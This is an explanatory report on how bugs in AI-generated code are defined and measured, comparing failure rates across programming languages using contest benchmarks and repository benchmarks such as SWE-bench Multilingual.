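# Bugs in AI-generated code: effects on large codebases and differences between languages and domains

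## What counts as a bug in generated code, and how is it measured?

AI code generation means writing software with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next. Early tools completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones can take a request in plain English, edit a dozen files and produce a finished change. Their code contains mistakes, as human code does. Anyone who runs a large software project will want to know whether the tools add to its bugs, and whether they are more reliable in some programming languages and kinds of software than in others. The answers vary a lot with what researchers count as a bug and what they divide the count by.

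### Completion, chat and agents

Line completion proposes the rest of a line, or the next few lines, while the programmer types. Code editors have had some form of it for about thirty years, according to eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development*, a report from the EU agency that runs large border and justice databases, and language models replaced earlier methods from about 2020. In a chat, the programmer describes a problem and gets back a block of code to paste in or adapt. Completion and chat are both code suggestion tools, which propose code and leave a person to decide where it goes. A coding agent, by contrast, reads the project, edits several files, runs commands and tests, and submits a finished change.

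The distinction between completion and agents matters for bugs because an agent has usually built the program and run the tests, perhaps several times, before anyone looks at its code, while a completed line has not been run when the programmer accepts it. Some products offer both. GitHub Copilot, for example, started as a completion tool and now has an agent mode.

Among developers who use AI, slightly more use coding agents (66%) than chatbots (63%), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Surveys disagree on how many developers use agents overall. JetBrains reports in *AI Coding Agents* (2026) that 90% of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, while a smaller poll from late April, in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), puts weekly use at about 50%. The polls were too close together for a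 change in use to explain the gap, which probably comes from differences in who answered. Neither company is an ideal pollster. JetBrains sells agents, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, finds respondents for its annual survey mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

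In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their previous month's code, that they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help, and that 27% involved no AI. The shares total more than 100% because developers picked ranges. The 38% written with some AI help is the nearest figure for line completion, though it would also include chat. C and C++ developers wrote 38% of their code without AI, well above the average, so a raw count of AI bugs by language would partly measure how much developers use AI in each language.

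### Five ways for one function to fail

Suppose a programmer asks for a Java function that takes a day's transactions, in cents, and returns the average sale. Sales are positive numbers. Refunds are negative, and the average should ignore them. The tool produces this:

```java
static int averageSale(int[] cents) {
    int sum = 0, count = 0;
    for (int c : cents) {
        if (c > 0) { sum += c; count++; }
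    }
    return sum / count;
}
```

A compiler turns Java code into something a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. If the model had left out a bracket, or written `cents.average()`, which looks plausible but does not exist for a Java array, the programmer would have got a **compile error**. These mistakes do little harm, because nobody can ship a program that doesn't compile. Python also catches the missing bracket before the program starts, but a call to a function that doesn't exist normally fails only when that line runs.

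The version above compiles, but it will crash on a day with no sales, because `count` stays at zero and the program tries to divide by it. This is called a **runtime error**, and it can go unnoticed until that happens. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, reproduces a real example. The model GPT-3.5 wrote a Python function to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower-case or all upper-case, and the function crashed when one of the keys was a number.

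If the last line instead divided by `cents.length`, the number of all transactions including refunds, the function would give the wrong average. For sales of 1,000 and 2,000 and a refund of 500, it would return 1,000 instead of 1,500, without crashing or showing an error message. A person who knows the right answer could catch the bug, and so could a test, which is a small program that runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

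Tests catch only what they check, though. A version that overwrites every refund in the array with a zero before working out the average would still return 1,500 and pass the test. But it would also have changed the caller's data, so a refund report that reads the same array later would be missing the refunds. A fault like this has a good chance of becoming an **escaped bug**, one that gets past the compiler, the tests and the reviewers into the merged code. A bigger codebase has more places where other code might rely on that array.

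A function can also work but make the code harder to understand or maintain, which programmers call a **code smell**. It may duplicate a function the project already has, so the next person to change the refund rule has to find both. Gao and colleagues show a function by ChatGPT that declares a parameter called `maxSize` and never uses it. The function runs correctly, but the unused parameter misleads anyone reading the code.

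Gao and colleagues count code smells as bugs, along with crashes and slow code. Their classification puts poor readability and inconsistent style under "maintainability bugs", one of the two categories reported most often in the studies they reviewed. When a paper reports that bugs are widespread in generated code, some of those bugs may therefore be unused parameters. A narrower definition of a bug, as a flaw that makes a program do something it shouldn't, is more useful for judging whether software has become less reliable.

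### What a benchmark score measures

Most comparisons between models rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with tests attached. The usual score is **pass@1**, the share of tasks for which the first program generated passes every test. Give a model 100 tasks and run its first attempt at each. If 71 of those attempts pass all their tests, pass@1 is 71%. (A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers often generate several programs per task and average the results.)

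A program that passes nine of its ten tests counts as a failure, just like one that doesn't compile, so the score doesn't distinguish a missing bracket from a subtle error of logic. The score also depends on how good the tests are. HumanEval, an early and still common set of hand-written Python problems, has some tests that are wrong and others that check too little, according to Koohestani and colleagues (cited by Gao and colleagues).

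The share of AI-written code that is broken in a real project can differ from the share of suggestions that fail their tests, because programmers discard or repair some suggestions before merging them. Suppose a model scores 71%, so that 71 of 100 suggestions pass their tests. Programmers discard 15 of the 29 failures, repair 10 and merge the other 4 unchanged. They also discard 20 of the 71 that passed, because the suggestions were too long or weren't what they wanted just then. The team merges 65 suggestions, of which 4, or about 6%, are wrong. But code that passes its tests can still be wrong. If 6 of the 51 merged suggestions that passed have a fault that no test covers, then 10 of the 65 are wrong, or about 15%.

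Those numbers are invented, but programmers do discard generated code. eu-LISA cites a 2023 study in which programmers tended to dismiss suggestions longer than about ten lines, sometimes after spending time reviewing them. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer on trust. Agents that run the compiler and the tests can also fix many of their failed first attempts before a person sees them. All this filtering works best on obvious failures, so the wrong code that remains should contain a higher proportion of faults that are hard to spot, even if there is less wrong code overall.

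### Finding bugs in a project's history

A software project keeps its files and their full change history in a repository. Each recorded change is a commit, and a pull request is a proposed set of commits that others review before someone merges it. Researchers studying bugs in merged code have to search this history for evidence of them, and each kind of evidence is flawed in a different way.

**Static-analysis warnings** are the easiest data to collect. Static analysis inspects code automatically without running it, and a researcher can check a million lines overnight. But a warning is not the same as a bug. The warnings in the studies Gao and colleagues review include `ShortClassName`, for a class name that is too short, and `UnnecessaryImport`, for code that loads a library it doesn't need. Neither problem makes a program misbehave, though other warnings do point to error-prone code.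 The bug in `averageSale` that wipes out the refunds could easily pass without any warning, because overwriting an array is normal in Java. A rise in warnings can mean more bugs, untidier code, or a stricter set of rules.

**Reverts** are a more direct sign of real problems. A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one, usually because someone decided the earlier change was a mistake. Counting reverts misses bugs that programmers fixed with a new change, and it includes changes that the team withdrew for unrelated reasons, such as a postponed launch.

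**Bug reports** come from people who ran into a problem or thought they did, so some don't describe actual bugs. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (2025) checked 1,477 reports by hand and classified only 516 of them, about 35%, as actual bugs. Reports also depend on how much the code is used, since a broken function that nobody calls produces none.

A bug report has a further limitation, which is that it says when somebody noticed the problem and not which change caused it. To compare AI-written with human-written changes, researchers need the **bug-introducing change**, the commit or pull request that created the fault. The standard way to find it is **SZZ**, a method that takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. Here is an invented history for `averageSale`:

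- 3 March: commit A adds the function as shown above.
- 10 April: commit B, by a coding agent, changes the last line to divide by `cents.length`.
- 2 June: a user files bug report 512, saying that averages are too low on days with refunds.
- 5 June: commit C changes the line back to `count`, with the message "Fix #512".

SZZ starts with the last commit, C, and identifies it as a fix because its message contains the number of a bug report. It then lists the lines that C deleted or changed, in this case only the `return` line, and finds the commit that last touched that line before the fix. In Git, which most projects use to store their history, the command for this is `git blame`. It returns commit B, which SZZ marks as bug-introducing. If the history also records that an agent wrote B, the researchers can add one bug to the agents' count.

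Plain SZZ would have marked the wrong commit if somebody had re-indented the file in May, because the re-indenting commit would then have been the last to touch the `return` line. *AgentSZZ* (2026) lists several refinements that address such errors: one skips blank lines and comments, another skips merges between branches, and a third, which works only for Java, skips refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). SZZ can also mark the wrong commit when a fix includes unrelated changes. If commit C had also renamed a variable somewhere else, SZZ would have traced that line too and marked whichever commit wrote it.

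Some fixes only add code. For example, a programmer might repair the crash on days without sales by adding one line, `if (count == 0) return 0;`. SZZ then has no old line to start from, as *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) explains, so it misses commit A. This seems to be a particular problem for generated code. In a survey of practitioners that Gao and colleagues describe, omitted edge cases were among the hard-to-diagnose bugs in model-written code, and the natural fix for these is often to add a check.

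SZZ also misses bugs that nobody has fixed yet, because it works backwards from fixes. Bugs in recent code have had less time to be found and fixed, and most agent-written code is recent. Unless a study tracks agent-written and human-written code for the same length of time, it will make the agents look better than they are.

### Bugs per change, per line and in total

**Defect density** is the number of recorded bugs divided by some measure of the code or the work, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. The table shows an invented team that starts using agents and doubles its number of pull requests. The last two columns differ only in the length of the new pull requests.

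| One month | Before | After, longer changes | After, shorter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Lines per pull request | 100 | 150 | 60 |
| Bugs introduced | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Bugs per 100 pull requests | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 0.47 | 1.17 |

Bugs per change fell by 30%, so a reviewer is less likely to find a bug in any one pull request, and a study comparing individual AI-written and human-written changes would show an improvement. But the team now has 28 new bugs a month instead of 20, an increase of 40%, and its customers run into those bugs whatever the rate per change. People who disagree about whether AI "causes more bugs" sometimes do so because one is counting bugs per change and the other is counting total bugs.

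Bugs per line is the least reliable of the three measures. In the table, it halves or rises depending only on the length of the new code, with the same number of bugs in both cases. A tool that writes 150 lines where 60 would do gets a better score, although someone has to maintain the extra 90 lines.

The total number of bugs is the number of changes multiplied by the bugs per change, so a team that doubles its changes has to halve its bugs per change to keep the total the same. But 400 useful changes with 28 bugs might well be worth more to customers than 200 with 20, depending on what the extra changes do and how bad the bugs are, which a bug count doesn't measure.

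## How often do self-contained programs compile and pass tests in each language?

The simplest way to compare languages is to give a model the same problem in each and run the code it writes. Many of the best-known benchmarks, including HumanEval, don't allow this because they are only in Python. Translating one into Java means rewriting every test in Java too, and a mistake in a test can make Java look harder than it is.

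Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, avoided this problem by using programming contest problems. They started from LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark that collects new contest problems as they come out, and converted every test to a form that works in any language, where the program reads some text and prints an answer. For example, a test for a program that counts combinations has the input `5 2` and the expected output `10`.

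### The same problems in twelve languages

Ivanova and colleagues tested 24 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same problems in twelve languages. Each model wrote one program per problem without seeing compiler messages or test results, and each test had a six-second limit. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the pass@1 scores. The table shows results for five of the models on problems from February to May 2025. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and "medium" is a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers.

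| Pass@1 (%) | Python | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Go | Rust | C# | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 66.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3 | 39.7 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 |
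| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 27.0 | 21.8 |

The top three models score slightly higher in C++ than in Python on these problems, although programmers often regard C++ as much harder. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scores 1.2 points higher in C++, which is less than the variation between its runs. One possible reason is that the time limit is the same for every language. C++ programs usually run much faster, so an inefficient method might finish in time in C++ but not in Python.

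In Alibaba's original Qwen3 series, the gap between Python and C++ is larger for smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 6.6 points lower in C++ than in Python. The difference is 6.3 points at 14 billion parameters, 2.3 at 32 billion and 0.6 at 235 billion.

As a rule of thumb, strong models have no gap in C++ and weak ones have a large gap, but this pattern doesn't hold for Rust, a language with unusually strict rules about how programs use memory. A high Python score alone doesn't guarantee a high score in other languages. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has the best Python score of all 24 models but loses 26 points in Rust, about as many as Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-120B loses less than one point, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B loses about two. The gap in Rust therefore seems to depend more on model family than on size, and differences in training are the most likely reason. The most extreme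 case is OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which scores 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit training in several languages. Seed-Coder-8B, by contrast, is about equally weak in all the languages.

The average over all 24 models is about 48% for Python, 44% for Java and C++, and under 29% for Scala. This average hides the differences above and mostly reflects weaker models, since most of the 24 are a good deal weaker than GPT-OSS-120B.

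The low scores in C# and Scala may partly come from the test set-up. The paper lists Scala 2.11.8, a version from 2016, and gives two systems for running C#, one much older than the other. An old compiler rejects code that uses newer language features, even if the code is otherwise correct. DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.3% in Scala, only four points below its Python score, so a good model can do well in Scala.

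How long a model reasons can affect its score as much as the language does. With reasoning set to "low", GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.0% in Python, 55.4% in C++ and 56.0% in Rust. Each score is about 15 points lower than with longer reasoning, a difference close to the gap between the model's Python and Scala scores.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Ivanova and colleagues didn't test any proprietary ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, lists scores for models released up to October 2026 but doesn't break them down by language. The scores do show that models have improved. GPT-OSS-120B solved 62.4% of a set of real bug reports and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 80.0%, though the settings differed. OpenAI has released several newer models since.

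Current frontier models probably show little or no gap in performance between mainstream languages on problems this small, but this is an extrapolation. *CodeGolf Bench* (2026), which tested nine models from 2025 on writing very short programs, offers some support. Models that reason at length outperformed those that don't by a wider margin in C++, the harder language, than in Python.

### How the programs fail

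In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) separated the kinds of failure that pass@1 counts together. They gave six models 1,651 contest-style problems in Python, Java, C++, C and Rust, asked for five programs per problem, and recorded what happened in every test. The table shows their strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, and one of the weaker ones. The figures are averages over tests, so a program that passes two of its three tests counts as two-thirds passed.

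| Share of tests (%) | Passed | Wrong output | Too slow | Crashed | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Python | 70 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, C++ | 68 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Rust | 67 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Python | 38 | 34 | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, C++ | 35 | 32 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Rust | 24 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 42 |

Compile errors explain nearly all of the weaker model's trouble with Rust. 58% of its Rust programs compile, and the ones that compile pass about 41% of their tests (24 ÷ 58), compared with 38% for its Python programs. The same calculation for the other five models also gives a Rust figure close to the Python one or slightly above it. This comparison overstates Rust's results a little, because compile errors are more common on hard problems, so the programs that compile tend to be for easier ones. Still, it suggests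 that these models find a correct approach about as often in Rust as in Python, and that their additional failures in Rust come from code that doesn't compile.

Most of the compile errors are mundane. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, used a language model to sort 86,726 compile and runtime errors by cause. Its labels matched human labels in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error. The errors came from the C, C++, Java and Rust programs written for the same problems, including programs from a seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B.

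In C++, 57% of compile errors were missing imports, where the program uses part of the standard library without the line that loads it. In Java the figure was 8%, since Java loads its most basic library automatically. Mismatched types, such as text passed to a function that takes a number, made up 43% of compile errors in both Java and Rust. Another 17% of the Rust errors broke the language's ownership rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long.

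These errors become rare in better models. GPT-OSS-120B made 102 compile errors in C++ on the same problems where Qwen2.5-14B made 2,486, and only one of the 102 was a missing import. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing also reduced the total for C++ from 6,706 to 5,909.

### Why one study finds mostly compile errors

In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) tested nine small open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, on 2,707 problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, in up to twelve languages each. Of the submissions that LeetCode didn't accept, 63.25% failed to compile. By contrast, Ivanova and colleagues, who took some of their problems from the same site, found that wrong answers were the largest cause of failure for every model they tested.

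Part of the explanation is that Arefin's models were weak. The best, Yi-Coder-9B, averaged only 23.64%, and the stronger models in the study tended to have a smaller share of compile errors. But model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B appears in all three studies and fails differently across them. Its most common failure is a compile error in Arefin's results and a wrong answer in Ivanova and colleagues' results. In *PROBE*, its C++ programs gave wrong output in 38% of tests and failed to compile in 11%.

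Arefin's way of choosing submissions doesn't explain the difference either. Some attempts ran more than once after technical problems, and for each combination of problem, model and language, Arefin kept the submission that passed the largest share of its tests. A program that doesn't compile passes none, so this rule could only have reduced the number of compile errors counted.

The most likely remaining cause is the format. LeetCode calls a function with a required name and parameters rather than running a complete program, so in Java or C++ a correct solution under the wrong name won't compile. When Nogueira and colleagues adapted an earlier list of error types based on LeetCode, they had to remove the categories for such mistakes because complete programs can't contain them.

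Researchers also have to extract the code from the model's reply, and any explanation left around it will usually stop the program from compiling. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) raised one model's measured success from 24% to 56% by changing only how they extracted the code. Arefin used a simple method that looked for the marked code block. The 63.25% is therefore a poor guide to how often code from a current tool will fail to compile.

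### When a language reveals a fault

Kowalczuk and colleagues asked eight small open models to translate short programs from Python, Java and Go into five languages. The best was Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter code model from Mistral, and its failures varied sharply with the target language. Under 0.2% of its translations into Python had compile errors, but 31.6% had runtime errors, which in this study include timeouts. Among its translations into Go, 34.2% failed to compile.

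Compile errors alone can be a misleading measure of how safe a language is. Python had the fewest of these languages and Go had the most, but many of the Go errors were about imports and variables that the program never used. Go's compiler rejects these, while Python ignores them, and they don't make a program give wrong answers.

The same mistake can show up at different times in different languages. Nogueira and colleagues' error study includes a Java program with a loop that reads `dp[i - 2]` from an array. When `i` is 1, the program tries to read position −1, which doesn't exist, and Java stops it with an error. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so the program would continue with the wrong number. A C++ program will often read whatever is next to the array in memory and continue as well.

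| Fault | Python | Java | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a function that doesn't exist | Crash when the line runs | Compile error | Compile error | Compile error |
| Reading position −1 of an array | No sign | Crash | Often no sign | Crash |
| A whole number too large for its type | Doesn't arise: whole numbers grow as needed | No sign | Usually no sign | Crash in debug builds |
| Dividing by the wrong count | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |

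Overflow, the error in the third row, has a large effect on the statistics. Nogueira and colleagues counted 2,508 overflows in Rust, 44% of all Rust runtime errors, compared with 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++. The same models were solving the same problems, so they probably made many similar mistakes in the other three languages, where the program continued with a wrong number. Some Rust overflows would not be faults in those languages, though, because Rust programs usually number positions with a type that can't go below zero, so even a harmless-looking subtraction can overflow. By default, Rust checks for overflow only in debug builds, which programmers use during development. In a release build, the number wraps round without warning, as it does in Java.

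Misread input similarly caused 26% of runtime errors in Java and 22% in Rust, but only 4% in C++ and 1% in C. The usual C and C++ functions for reading input skip blank lines and spaces, so a program written for the wrong input layout may read the wrong values and print a wrong answer, whereas a typical Java or Rust program would crash.

About 77% of Codestral's translations into Java were correct, a higher share than for most other languages. Codestral probably just wrote better Java, perhaps because it had seen more of it in training, which Kowalczuk and colleagues mention as a possibility. They also suggest that this kind of early detection explains the result, since a Java program that compiles has already passed type checks and has fewer faults left to appear later. But early detection can't be the main reason, because fewer than 4% of Codestral's Java programs failed to compile. That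 is too few to explain why 6.8% of its Java programs had runtime errors, compared with 31.6% of its Python programs.

For escaped bugs, the compile rate matters less than the share of programs that compile, finish and give a wrong answer, since a reviewer could mistake those for working code. In *PROBE*, GPT-4.1-mini's share of wrong output was between 21% and 25% in all five languages, so the choice of language made little difference to these failures with a strong model. It made more difference with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, which gave wrong output in 36% of tests in C and 17% in Rust, where the compiler had already rejected 42% of its programs. A team using a weaker model in Rust would see many more failures but might still merge fewer bugs.

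### Contamination, short problems and repair

A benchmark score is too high if the model saw the answers in training, which is called contamination. The risk is high for contest problems because their solutions are widely available online. Ivanova and colleagues limited it by using problems that came out after most of the models' training data ended. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 85.6% in Python on all 1,055 problems, including older ones, and 74.0% on the newest. The newer problems may also be harder, so contamination may not account for the whole drop.

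For this model at least, the older problems inflate the scores but barely change the gap between Python and Rust. The model scored 58.8% in Rust on the full set and 47.7% on the newest problems, about 26 or 27 points below its Python score in both cases.

The other studies are less protected against models having memorised solutions. *PROBE*, the error study and most of *CodeTransBenchmark* use problems from CodeNet, which IBM published in 2021. Kowalczuk and colleagues added 14 tasks of their own as a check, but that is too few to rule memorisation in or out. Python and C++ are the most common languages in CodeNet, so memorised solutions could favour those two. GPT-5.2 could also have seen even the newest problems in Multi-LCB, because its training data ends on 31 August 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. A fair test of current models would need problems from 2026.

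All these problems are also short. Each solution is a single file that uses little beyond the standard library and doesn't have to fit into anyone else's code. Reading text input, which causes many of the crashes in Java and Rust, is a bigger part of a contest program than of most real software.

Even within this narrow range, difficulty matters far more than language. Nogueira and colleagues grouped the *PROBE* problems into four levels by the complexity of human solutions. GPT-4.1-mini's pass@1 fell from 77% at the easiest level to 20% at the hardest, while changing the language moved its share of passed tests by at most five points. In the error study, missing imports fell from 39% of compile errors at the easiest level to 26% at the hardest, while mismatched types and undeclared variables made up a larger share. Those two errors are mistakes in fitting together the parts of a program,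 and real projects have many more parts than these programs do.

The main scores also come from a single attempt, without the repairs that a coding agent would make. When Nogueira and colleagues allowed two rounds of repair after feedback, pass@1 rose by about 5 points on average and 6 points in Rust. Compile errors in Rust fell by 8 points, but wrong output rose by 3 points because some repaired programs now ran but gave the wrong answer. The error study also found that removing a fault often didn't make the program correct. After feedback, 68% of missing-import errors disappeared from programs that still failed their tests, and only 12% of the programs with such an error became fully correct.

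Kowalczuk and colleagues got a larger improvement from a single repair round, which raised Codestral's pass rate from 56% to 70%. Their feedback was more detailed. When a program gave wrong output, the feedback included the input, the expected output and the program's output, whereas in *PROBE* it included only the fact that the program had failed. Even so, the repair round removed more than a third of Codestral's compile errors and runtime errors but only about a sixth of its wrong outputs. Wrong outputs rose from 22% to 27% of failures.

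## Does the difference between languages remain in real repositories?

Most work on a large project consists of small changes to code that other people wrote, so a model that writes good C++ from scratch, as in a contest problem, could still do badly in a C++ project with thousands of files. Researchers use repository benchmarks to measure how well models make such changes. These benchmarks take their tasks from the histories of real projects.

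### How a repository benchmark works

Each task starts from an issue that the project's developers have already resolved, usually a bug report or feature request. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. The researchers then run hidden tests on the agent's change, including tests the developers added with their own fix.

For the invented `averageSale` function, the agent would get bug report 512 and the code from just before the fix on 5 June. One hidden test would check that sales of 1,000 and 2,000 with a refund of 500 give an average of 1,500. This test fails on the old code and must pass after the agent's change. Other tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing, so a fix that breaks something else doesn't count. The agent solves the task only if all these tests pass, though a wrong change can sometimes pass them.

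The tasks are not a random sample of programming work. Kabir, who developed SWE-bench Multilingual with the team behind the Python-only benchmark SWE-bench, rejected issues that were too vague or whose tests would fail a valid solution. The developers' own fixes for the remaining issues changed a median of only 10 lines. Kabir also excluded about 30% of the candidate projects because they couldn't be built or took too long to build or test. This probably excluded more large C++ projects than large Ruby ones, since C++ code has to be compiled before it can be tested.

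### Rust in two benchmarks from 2025

ByteDance's *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 tasks from 39 projects in seven languages. ByteDance also ran its agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages, none of them Python. The first results for Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-bench Multilingual both include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the table, MSWE-agent and MopenHands are ByteDance's multilingual versions of the agents SWE-agent and OpenHands.

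| Tasks solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Python | Java | Rust | C and C++ | Go | JavaScript and TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench, MSWE-agent | 45.8 | 23.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Multi-SWE-bench, MopenHands | 52.2 | 21.9 | 15.9 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-agent | – | 53.5 | 58.1 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 34.9 |

Rust has the highest score of any language in SWE-bench Multilingual with SWE-agent, but the second-lowest in Multi-SWE-bench with the closely related MSWE-agent. The model didn't become worse at Rust between the two experiments, so the tasks or the agent software must explain the lower ranking.

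The choice of projects probably explains a large part of the difference between the two benchmarks' results. Of the 239 Rust tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, 132 come from clap, a library for reading command-line options, while SWE-bench Multilingual has no tasks from clap. The four Rust projects that appear in both benchmarks supply only 63 of the 239 tasks. The Go score in Multi-SWE-bench depends even more on one project, because 397 of its 428 tasks come from GitHub's command-line tool.

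Single projects also affect language scores in SWE-bench Multilingual. A third of its Go tasks come from the web server Caddy, where the agent solved 2 of 14. Without Caddy, the Go score would rise from 31% to 39%. In Rust, the agent solved all five tasks from the command shell Nushell but only two of seven from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code. Kabir found no clear link between a language's score and the length of the developers' fixes. Rust fixes were longer than average, yet Rust had the best score.

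The agent software also affects the results. On the same TypeScript tasks, with the same model, MSWE-agent solved 11.2% and MopenHands 2.2%. While adapting OpenHands, ByteDance's researchers found a bug that turned tabs into spaces when the agent exported its changes, so some of them couldn't be applied. They noted that the fix was especially important for Go, which normally uses tabs for indentation. If they had missed the bug, Go would have looked harder for the model, even if the model's code was fine.

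Python's lead in Multi-SWE-bench is too large to blame on one project, but the Python tasks were also easier. ByteDance's annotators estimated how long each task in the other seven languages would take a person, and SWE-bench Verified came with human difficulty ratings of its own for the Python tasks. By these estimates, 68% of the JavaScript tasks would take an hour or more, compared with 9% of the Python tasks. This can be corrected for, roughly, by taking MopenHands' JavaScript score at each level of difficulty and weighting the levels as they occur in Python. The JavaScript score then rises from 5% to about 16%, still far below the 52% for Python. (This is a rough figure, since JavaScript has only ten easy tasks.)

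So difficulty, as the annotators judged it, explains only part of Python's lead. The rest could come from the language, training data, or the agents, whose original versions were designed for the Python tasks in SWE-bench.

### Current scores are close to the maximum

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, solves 96.6% of SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 43% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first run. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, an index of benchmark scores, takes the 96.6% figure from Anthropic's system card and describes it as an average of five trials at the model's highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.5% in July. Smaller models still score far lower, and the two lowest scores in the index, both for IBM models, are 41.9% and 30.8%.

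The index doesn't break these scores down by language, but Fable 5.2's overall score limits how large the differences can be. It solved 96.6% of 300 tasks, which leaves about 10 failures per trial. Even if all of those failures were among the 42 C and C++ tasks, the model would still solve about 76% of those tasks, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved in its best language.

The total gives almost no information about C++ alone. SWE-bench lists 30 tasks in C and only 12 in C++, 11 of them from a single text-formatting library. Ten failures could in principle all be among those 12, though that is very unlikely, so a high overall score guarantees little for a language with so few tasks.

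Ten remaining failures are too few to show much about differences between languages. If they were spread evenly, each group of about 43 tasks would have one or two, and one more failure would lower that group's score by more than two points. Contamination is also possible because the developers' fixes have been public since 2025 or earlier.

### Writing a test that reproduces a bug

Agents still fail much more often when they have to write a test for a reported bug. *MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark mainly from the tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. The agent again gets an issue report and the old code, but it writes tests instead of fixing the bug. At least one of its tests must fail on the old code and pass once the researchers apply the developers' fix, and none may fail after the fix.

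Reproducing bugs with tests matters for merged code because a project's existing tests often don't cover a newly reported problem. An agent that can't reproduce the problem has no good way to check its fix. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Opus 5, wrote at least one test that failed on the old code in 89% of tasks. In 79% of tasks, at least one such test also passed after the fix, and in 65% the whole set of tests met the requirements. A test that still fails after a correct fix could lead an agent to change code that was already right.

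The table shows the strongest model that Kusama and colleagues tested with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They ran the agents on 340 tasks, but the two lower rows describe the full benchmark of 1,963 tasks.

| | Python | Java | TypeScript | JavaScript | Go | Rust | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5, success (%) | 82.5 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 62.2 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 52.5 |
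| Codex with GPT-6 Astra, success (%) | 67.5 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 44.4 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Average project size (thousand lines) | 704 | 904 | 828 | 168 | 102 | 93 | 161 | 994 |
| Lines changed in the developers' tests | 24 | 79 | 91 | 87 | 123 | 122 | 113 | 294 |

Claude Code is 30 points better in Python than in C++, and Codex 22.5 points. The percentages fit 40 tasks in each of these languages, so Claude Code succeeded on 33 Python tasks and 21 C++ tasks. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance in the selection of tasks could have moved the gap. The standard error of the difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* tasks each, is

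√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ) = √( 0.825 × 0.175/40 + 0.525 × 0.475/40 ) ≈ 0.099

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 19 points, so the interval runs from about 11 to 49 points. The same calculation for Codex gives an interval from about 1 to 44 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take around 600 tasks per language.

Even these intervals are too narrow. The formula treats the 40 tasks as independent, but the C++ tasks come from at most five projects, and tasks from the same project tend to be difficult in the same ways. Choosing to compare Python with C++ because they looked furthest apart also exaggerates the gap.

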